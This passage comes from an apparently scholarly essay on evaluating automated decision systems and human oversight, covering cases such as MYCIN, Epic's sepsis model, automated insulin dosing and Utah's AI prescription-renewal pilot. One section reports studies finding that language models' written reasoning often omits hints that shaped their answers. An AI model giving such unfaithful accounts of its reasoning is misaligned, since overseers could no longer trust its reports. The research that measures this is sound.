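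Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the bacteria. It had over 200 rules, each with some conditions and a conclusion, and it could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Experts also disagree with each other, so MYCIN's score is much easier to interpret alongside human scores. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate treatments for ten meningitis patients without telling them who had proposed each one. The specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Ten patients are too few to show that MYCIN was better.

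### Whether a language model's reasons count

MYCIN explained a recommendation by displaying the rules that had produced it, whereas a language model generates its explanation as further text, which may leave out what influenced the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues tested whether models' explanations cite the facts that influenced their answers. They changed one fact in a question at a time, then compared the facts that changed the model's answer with the facts the model cited. On medical questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared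 with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got a more encouraging result later that year. It used hints so complicated that a model could exploit them only by reasoning in writing, and that reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the percentages may no longer hold. But the experiments give developers a reason to test a model's explanations before relying on them.

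A doctor can judge a model's stated reasons without knowing how it produced its recommendation. If the model recommends one antibiotic and the stated reason is that the patient is allergic to another, she can check the allergy, and if it is real, the reason is a good one for this patient. But a competent model must also make good recommendations for future patients, and good stated reasons are evidence of this only if they match what produces the recommendations. The developer can check whether they match by deleting the allergy from the file and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

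### Deciding what to test

Before testing a system, a developer should write down which decision it will make and for whom. "Helps with emergency patients" is too vague to test, but from "decides which adults with chest pain a doctor sees within ten minutes," the developer can tell who belongs in the test and what counts as a mistake.

If a system gets its information from patients, the developer should include patients in the test. For *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. Language models working directly from the scenarios identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, partly because they left out important details. Those models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing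 details, but a developer can find that out only by testing it with ordinary people.

The developer must also choose what to compare the system with, such as the average practitioner, the best practitioner, or no service at all. A system can pass one comparison and fail another. The affected person has most reason to care about what she would otherwise get, which might be a good family doctor or, if she lives three hours from the nearest clinic, nothing. But a system that is better than no service may also replace an existing one, for example if a clinic stops answering refill requests because patients can use an app. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues are stricter, and would let a system work without close human control only if it is better than a human at the task.

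### A sepsis model in a new hospital

A system that works well in one hospital may work badly in another. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within days, and early antibiotics help. The medical records company Epic used 405,000 patient encounters at three American health systems to develop a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

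The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and in 2,552 of them the patient developed sepsis. At the alert threshold the study used, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases. Only 183 of the correct alerts concerned patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Hospitals can choose a different threshold, which is a value judgement like the one in the triage example, but no threshold could have fixed the underlying score. The score ranked a randomly chosen stay with sepsis above a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and random guessing would give 50%.

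Epic objected that the Michigan study ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before they use the model. If so, Epic's published figures did not describe how the model would perform before tuning. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data, so the Michigan figures are not evidence that the current version performs badly.

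The original model was useful in at least one hospital, MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients there to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists also saw the model's warnings. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. The trial tested the warnings together with a pharmacist who acted on them, in a department where most patients had just arrived.

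A model's measured accuracy also depends on when in a patient's stay it makes its predictions. Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan tested the model again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Its score ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time across predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors already suspected an infection by the time of the better predictions, so a hospital that wants early warnings should ask for the accuracy measured before that order.

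### Subgroups, limits and later changes

A good average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose a developer tests a prescription program on 30,000 requests, 300 of them for patients with advanced kidney disease, and finds three serious errors, all in those patients. The overall error rate is 1 in 10,000, but the rate for patients with the disease is 1 in 100. The developer should look at such groups separately. It should choose them for medical or social reasons before seeing the results, because anyone who checks enough groups afterwards will find one that did badly by chance.

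If a system performs poorly on one group of patients, the whole project need not stop, because the developer can program the system to pass those patients to a doctor. This works well if the system can identify them from reliable data, such as a recorded age or a drug's name, but less well if identifying them depends on something nobody has recorded, such as a kidney disease the patient doesn't know about.

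Conditions can also change after a successful test. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed its patients so much that the model was producing spurious warnings. Someone had to notice this and have the authority to act. A developer can make both easier by tracking how often the system gives each output, since a sudden jump in alerts is visible long before death counts are available.

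### How many clean trials are enough

Some errors are so serious that even a low rate is unacceptable, and low rates are difficult to establish. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

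(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But a developer who wants to show that fatal errors happen less than once in 10,000 decisions needs about 30,000 trials without one, or about 47,000 if one occurs.

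Real trials usually provide weaker evidence than this. Reviewers overlook errors, and if they catch only half, the bound doubles. Errors also come in clusters. Suppose the 30,000 trials are ten renewals each for 3,000 patients, and a program that misreads a patient's file once tends to misread it again. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between the same patient's trials. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 5,500 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,800. Changing conditions are harder to correct for, because no formula gives the weight that last year's trials should get once the patients, the drugs or the software have changed.

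A new doctor doesn't need to be tested on 30,000 cases because she has spent years under supervision, and other doctors know roughly what mistakes to expect from someone with her training. Her bad habits also affect only her own patients. A developer can get some of the same protection by starting small and making errors easy to reverse, which reduces how much it has to prove in trials beforehand.

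### Insulin without a doctor's approval

One of the best recent trials of a system that makes a medical decision on its own tested automated insulin dosing. People with diabetes can wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, connected by a program that predicts their blood sugar and adjusts the dose every few minutes. Nobody approves each adjustment, though patients still enter information about meals.

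In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), Yogish Kudva and colleagues randomly assigned 215 patients to a system that doses insulin automatically and 104 to continue their usual insulin treatment. Everyone got a glucose sensor, so the comparison tested the automatic dosing and not the extra information from the sensor. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and lower is better for these patients.

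| | Automated insulin | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, start | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| HbA1c, after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time in the target glucose range, start | 48% | 51% |
| Time in the target glucose range, over 13 weeks | 64% | 52% |

This is strong evidence because the standard is clear and the researchers compared the system with the treatment patients would otherwise have had. The pump's manufacturer paid for the trial, but blood test results are hard to interpret generously.

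The trial is less informative about rare harm. One patient in the automated group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. At one dosing decision every five minutes, the 215 patients would have gone through about 5.6 million decisions, but a patient's successive doses are not independent, so it is better to count patients. One in 215 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2% over 13 weeks. The result also applies only to a program that does one narrow job with a constant stream of measurements. It shows that a medical decision made without a doctor can pass a demanding test, but a chatbot that interviews patients would have to pass a separate one.

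### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 such a chatbot began renewing prescriptions in Utah, where the law normally reserves this for licensed professionals. The state can temporarily waive its rules for companies that want to try out AI. It did so for the company Doctronic in an agreement signed in October 2025 and published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

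A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The program compares the photo with a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A doctor must take over if the database shows a different dose from the label. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

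Software can enforce these limits reliably, but the limits do less to remove risk from the drugs that are still allowed. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that it had excluded all injectable drugs for safety. Its original list of 191 drugs still included apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients.

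The agreement has three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients soon after it goes out. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the rate of such errors could still be as high as 1 in 83 by the rule of three. After all 1,250, it could be as high as 1 in 417. The first 250 patients amount to little more than one for each drug on the list. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describe a more demanding plan, with 250 reviewed prescriptions in each class of drugs. The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no figure that the company must reach.

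Monthly samples can easily miss rare errors. If ten renewals in a month were seriously wrong, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Sampling would probably find a persistent fault within a few months, but patients would be taking the wrong drugs in the meantime.

#### What the evidence shows so far

Doctronic supported its application with its own study comparing its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits. The treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnoses matched in 81%. Moor's question about the nature of the competence is useful here, because working out why someone has a sore throat is a different task from noticing that a patient who has taken a drug for six years should now stop.

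The state published results from the first five months of renewals in May. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages would come out as follows.

| The program's output | The reviewing doctor's opinion | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Send to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Send to a doctor | Thought this overly cautious | 87 |

When a doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests where neither did. This procedure could only raise the rate of agreement, since no second doctor reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved. Utah reports in its slides *Healthcare AI* that doctors agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. That comparison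 is sensible when the standards for a decision are partly fuzzy, but equal rates of disagreement can hide very different errors. Two doctors might disagree about whether a blood test from last spring is recent enough, while a doctor and a program might disagree because the program missed a drug interaction.

About three months into the pilot, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the risk in the disputed cases was no higher than "minor-to-moderate", according to Doctronic's analyses. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system.

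These are good early signs, but the sample is small and the reviewing doctors work with Doctronic. They also judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the program missed it, the doctor might make the same mistake. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if a doctor who had not seen the program's notes also interviewed some of the patients.

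The program may also change after it is tested. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That could help patients, but the tuned program would approve requests that the tested one had passed to doctors, and it would have no track record on them. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

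#### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

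The board and the company may have compared the program with different things. The board described what a renewal ought to involve, while Doctronic claimed in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If that is true, a program that asks eight kinds of question might be safer than current practice and still fall short of the board's standard. Someone could test this by applying the same review to a sample of ordinary renewals from Utah clinics.

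A clinic usually has the patient's records, though. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the program should need access to them too, and compares this with the information clinicians have when they renew prescriptions. The state has since listed better health-record requirements among its improvements to the pilot and set up a working group with the board.

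Other doctors object more to the lack of proof than to AI prescribing itself. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose prescription renewals that no doctor has approved until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania says the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts would accept AI prescribing if it met standards as rigorous as those for doctors. One model the state is considering takes a similar approach, with federal evaluation followed by a supervised "digital residency" and then continuing enforcement.

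The case for the pilot is that people go without medicine when renewing it is too much trouble. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. Even if he is right, no one has yet shown that this program gets more people to take their medicines. At the three-month update, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

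Doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so the pilot had not yet tested the program acting alone. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more medical pilots that Utah had approved by then. In one of them, Nolla Health uses AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctors check only the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, so a failure rate of 3% could go undetected. That rate would be alarming for a blood thinner, but it may be acceptable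 for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and dry skin.

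## Whether a human reviewer makes delegation acceptable

When Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the prescription pilot, the state replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Many developers and deployers answer critics the same way, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of certain high-stakes systems. A reviewer who caught the system's mistakes and took responsibility for the result would remove two of the reasons for calling a delegation irresponsible. She might also satisfy someone who thinks a person should make the decision, if she really made it herself.

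### What a reviewer needs

The caseworker who checks the benefit program's refusals needs time. If he has 200 claims to review in an eight-hour day, he has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read the program's recommendation but not the medical reports. *Green* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Soldiers may have even less time. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three pilots. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and their displays were confusing and often wrong.

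The caseworker also needs information. If his screen shows only "refuse" and a confidence score, he has no basis for disagreeing. To catch the mistake in the woman's claim, he has to see the wage record and its date, or be able to phone her and ask whether she still has the job. He needs enough skill to decide the claim himself, and the authority to reverse the refusal without needing approval from three other people.

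Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system without being punished for it. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted, and that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide. But if the report is right, those employees had little real power to override it.

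Deployers control most of these conditions, since they set the workload and decide whom to punish. But the developer controls most of what the reviewer sees, and can foresee that a hospital or agency buying a program to save on staff will probably not hire enough people to check it.

### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats use the phrase *meaningful human control* for control real enough to make it fair to hold a person responsible for what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complain that designers had no detailed theory of what this means. They point out that someone can be "in the loop" and control very little, for example if her whole job is to push a button when a light goes on. She may also be able to affect the outcome without understanding what the system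 can and can't do.

They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. In their full account, that person has to understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

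Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a hypothetical program that plans hospital discharges. It decides that a patient can go home and have physical therapy there, although she cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs and no lift. The data available to the program do not include the stairs.

The hospital's reason for sending patients home is that they can recover there safely. The stairs determine whether this patient can, but the program would produce the same output if she lived in a bungalow, so it fails the tracking condition. The developer could fix this by adding a question about stairs, or the hospital could have a nurse ask every patient about her home before approving the plan. The program and the nurse together would then track the reason, although the program alone still would not.

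Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. According to Janhonen and colleagues, a lawsuit accuses UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan. Such an algorithm would track an insurer's financial reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require it to track the relevant *moral* reasons, but their two conditions do not settle how to weigh a patient's recovery against the next patient's need for the bed.

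The nurse's signature on the plan does not satisfy the tracing condition if she signs forty plans a day and cannot see which data the program used, because she then doesn't understand the program's limits. A product manager at the developer who knew that the program had no housing data and sold it anyway fits the condition much better. Tracing can therefore lead to the people who built the system rather than to the reviewer.

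Neither condition requires a reviewer. The automated insulin pump responds to a patient's blood sugar every few minutes, and its makers understand what it does, so it could meet both conditions even though nobody approves the doses. A discharge program could fail both even if a hurried nurse reviews its output.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers with good working conditions still make mistakes, and one of the most common causes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cummings cites a flight-simulation experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed at least some incorrect automated directions, although they could have checked other instruments that contradicted them. Expertise gives only limited protection. Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised study from 2023 in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall,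 but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with its misleading output. The clinicians denied in interviews that the AI had misled them, so a reviewer's confidence that she is paying attention is poor evidence that she is.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But these were experienced doctors,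 and the drop came within months. If they did lose skill, they would also be worse at noticing when the AI missed something.

Cummings is more worried about reviewers' sense of responsibility. She argues that a computer interface can become a *moral buffer*, which lets people distance themselves from their actions. One source is physical or emotional distance. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 35% refused to go on when the other person was out of sight, compared with 70% when he was beside them. A caseworker who approves refusals on a screen never meets the claimants either. The other is a tendency to treat the computer as an authority, so that the caseworker thinks the program made the decision.

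Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a system that estimates how likely intensive-care patients are to die. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, and did not want it to decide when to stop treatment. In *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn worried that doctors would find it hard to override once consulting it had become normal practice. Doctors rarely have to explain following the system's prediction, but one who keeps treating a patient against it has to explain herself if he dies three weeks later, after a great deal of suffering and expense. The system could therefore end up deciding when treatment stops, even if no one changes the software or the hospital's policy.

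Neither Cummings nor Friedman and Kahn show that APACHE had this effect, so it remains a worry about what could happen. Designers and managers may be able to weaken the buffer. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator made fewer errors of automation bias. Telling people that they are responsible may do less. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the car. However, their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

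### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer can also bear too much responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the reviewer's position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system. Blaming this person protects the system and the people behind it.

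Elish's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had done too little to keep its safety drivers from growing complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

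She was at fault, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had her monitor a machine for hours when it hardly ever needed intervention, a task people are known to do badly. Elish also discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers blamed mainly on human error. The operators did shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading.

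In the benefit case, the agency could tell the woman that her caseworker approved the refusal, and the software company could tell the agency that its program only makes recommendations. Both statements would be true. The caseworker would have to answer for an error he could not have found with two minutes and no wage record.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Even a conscientious reviewer can add more mistakes than he removes. Suppose the benefit program gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and a caseworker reviews them all. He catches 15 of the program's errors (30%), leaving 35, but wrongly overturns 38 of the 950 correct outputs (4%). The agency ends up with 73 wrong decisions instead of 50.

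He was right to accept the program's output far more often than not, and a 4% rate of mistaken reversals sounds low. The trouble is that correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1. If the program's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and he overturns a share *w* of the correct outputs, he reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

With an error rate of 5%, review reduces the total number of errors only if *c*, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is more than 19 times *w*, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. A caseworker who wrongly overturns 4% of correct outputs would need to catch more than 76% of the errors. The table shows several changes that would reverse the result.

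| | Program's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| Reviewer overturns only 1% of correct outputs | 50 | 15 | About 10 | About 45 |
| Program is wrong in 150 cases | 150 | 45 | 34 | 139 |
| Reviewer sees only the 200 most doubtful claims, which include 40 of the errors | 50 | 12 | About 6 | About 44 |

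The last change is often the easiest for a developer to make, but it works only if the program's confidence scores are reliably lower when it is wrong. It may also help the caseworker catch more than 30%, because it gives him five times as long for each claim.

Counting errors also assumes they are all equally bad. If the 15 errors he caught were refusals that would have made people lose their homes, and the 38 he introduced were small overpayments, the agency should keep him. His review reduces the total harm only if the errors he caught were, on average, more than about two and a half times as bad as the ones he introduced.

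These figures are invented, but research suggests that the problem is real. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

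When people were better than the AI, they tended to gain from working with it, probably because they could tell when to ignore it. When the AI was better, adding people tended to lower its performance, so a person and an AI together will not necessarily outperform either one alone. Most of these experiments tested people who received advice while deciding, not officials checking a long queue of outputs, so they do not show how often real reviewers do harm.

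### How choice affects felt responsibility

Some people want a reviewer mainly so that somebody feels responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a system's design affects that feeling. They recruited 280 people online and analysed results from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

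Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups either. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that ratings of the AI's responsibility also did not differ, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

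The group with one action also made the most accurate choices, since the AI had removed all the wrong ones. Participants in this group could still decline to act, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Declining could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice. A caseworker who can only approve a refusal or leave it in the queue is in a similar position.

The participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and the study measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The feeling was fairly accurate in the group with one action, because they had almost no control. More troubling, people felt about as responsible with two actions as with six, so a developer might be able to make reviewers feel responsible by adding a second button, even a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this, but the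 second action in their experiment was a real alternative, so they did not test whether a useless one would have the same effect.

### Two arguments against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot provide the oversight that most of the policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make decisions worse by overriding it. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by offering a safeguard that does not work. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to the operator, a pattern known as a moral crumple zone.

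He would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review and approve the justification before the agency went ahead. Such evidence would have shown that the caseworker's review increased the number of errors from 50 to 73.

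Small agencies may not be able to run the tests that Green's proposal requires, and the proposal does not directly cover private hospitals or employers. A government that dropped its human review rule before setting up anything better could also leave people with no protection. But the proposal correctly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a reviewer makes the system safe.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on research on pilots, drivers and plant operators. They start with the irony, described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, that people automate a task because a machine does it better and then ask a person to check the machine. The person often can't follow the machine's work quickly enough. She can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, she comes to trust the machine too much, and her skills fade. Zerilli and colleagues call this the control problem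 and doubt that training can solve it.

Human review is least effective for systems that are usually right but not reliable enough to use unchecked. A reviewer stays alert if a program is obviously unreliable, but if it is right 95% of the time, she stops checking and misses the remaining errors. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a tool only if it is significantly better than a skilled person, with some exceptions. It then no longer matters much if reviewers accept whatever the tool recommends.

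The tool has to be *significantly* better because a small advantage in a test can easily disappear in practice. If caseworkers deciding alone make 60 errors in 1,000 and the program makes 50, even a reviewer who approves everything leaves claimants slightly better off if those rates hold. But the estimate may be wrong or conditions may change, and a complacent reviewer won't notice. The program's errors may also be worse than a person's, or all fall on the same group of claimants. A larger margin leaves room for these possibilities. The standard is harder to defend where no skilled person is available, for the same reasons that made it hard to choose a comparison for medical systems.

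Zerilli and colleagues also recommend dividing a decision into parts, so that the machine handles those it does extremely well and people do real work on the rest. They praise New Zealand's accident compensation agency, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts around 96% of them. In 2018 it planned to let a program approve simple claims without any human check. The program could not decline a claim and had to pass anything complicated to staff. Its worst mistake would be to pay someone who was not entitled, so nobody would lose an income because a reviewer was tired. The benefit program's developer could likewise give it no power to refuse claims. Staff would still need to avoid treating a claim as suspicious just because the program had left it for them to resolve.

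### What the developer still has to do

If a developer cites human review as a reason to think its system is safe, it should test the system and the reviewers together. During a trial, it can add claims with known errors to caseworkers' queues, at their normal workload, and count how many errors they catch. If the true catch rate is 30%, a trial with 100 such claims would usually measure it to within about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to show that caseworkers miss most errors. The developer also has to measure how often caseworkers overturn correct outputs, and make sure none of the planted refusals reaches a real claimant. Zerilli and colleagues think planted errors could also help keep reviewers alert after the trial.

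The developer should tell the reviewer what the program leaves out. "This recommendation does not take the patient's home into account" would be more useful to the discharge nurse than a confidence score, because she would then know what to ask. For some cases, the program could also hide its recommendation until the reviewer has entered her own, which would show whether she can still decide without it. This takes time, so a busy hospital may switch the feature off.

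Janhonen and colleagues object to vendors who sell a product as decision support when it amounts to "decision substitution". If a clinic doesn't allow enough time for anyone to assess the factors behind a recommendation, the doctor who accepts it has made little of the decision. The developer often knows this. When a customer plans to have one caseworker approve 400 refusals a day, the developer should require the same evidence of the system's competence as it would if the system sent out refusals by itself, even if the manual tells staff to check every output, because they won't have time to do so.

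The developer should also have the program log what was on the reviewer's screen and how long she had the case open. Employers could misuse these logs to push staff to work faster, so the developer should limit who can see them. But without the logs, the caseworker cannot prove that the wage record's date never appeared on the screen.

A person can do far more good by hearing objections than by checking every output. The woman who lost her benefit knows that she left her job, a fact that neither the program nor the caseworker had. An official who hears her appeal learns this from her, and spends time only on disputed claims. But many people never appeal, often because they don't know what went wrong. The developer can make an appeal more likely by having the program print in the refusal letter the fact it relied on, with the employer's name and the date of the record.

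## Who answers when many people and a learning system produce the outcome

An appeal may restore the woman's benefit without establishing who should have prevented the mistake. The caseworker relied on the program, the programmer relied on the wage records, and the manager who bought the program relied on the company's tests. Each can truthfully point to someone else. Some philosophers think someone is responsible in such cases, but that the way organisations make and sell software hides who it is. Others think that when a system learns its behaviour from data, there may be no one responsible.

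### Four barriers to accountability

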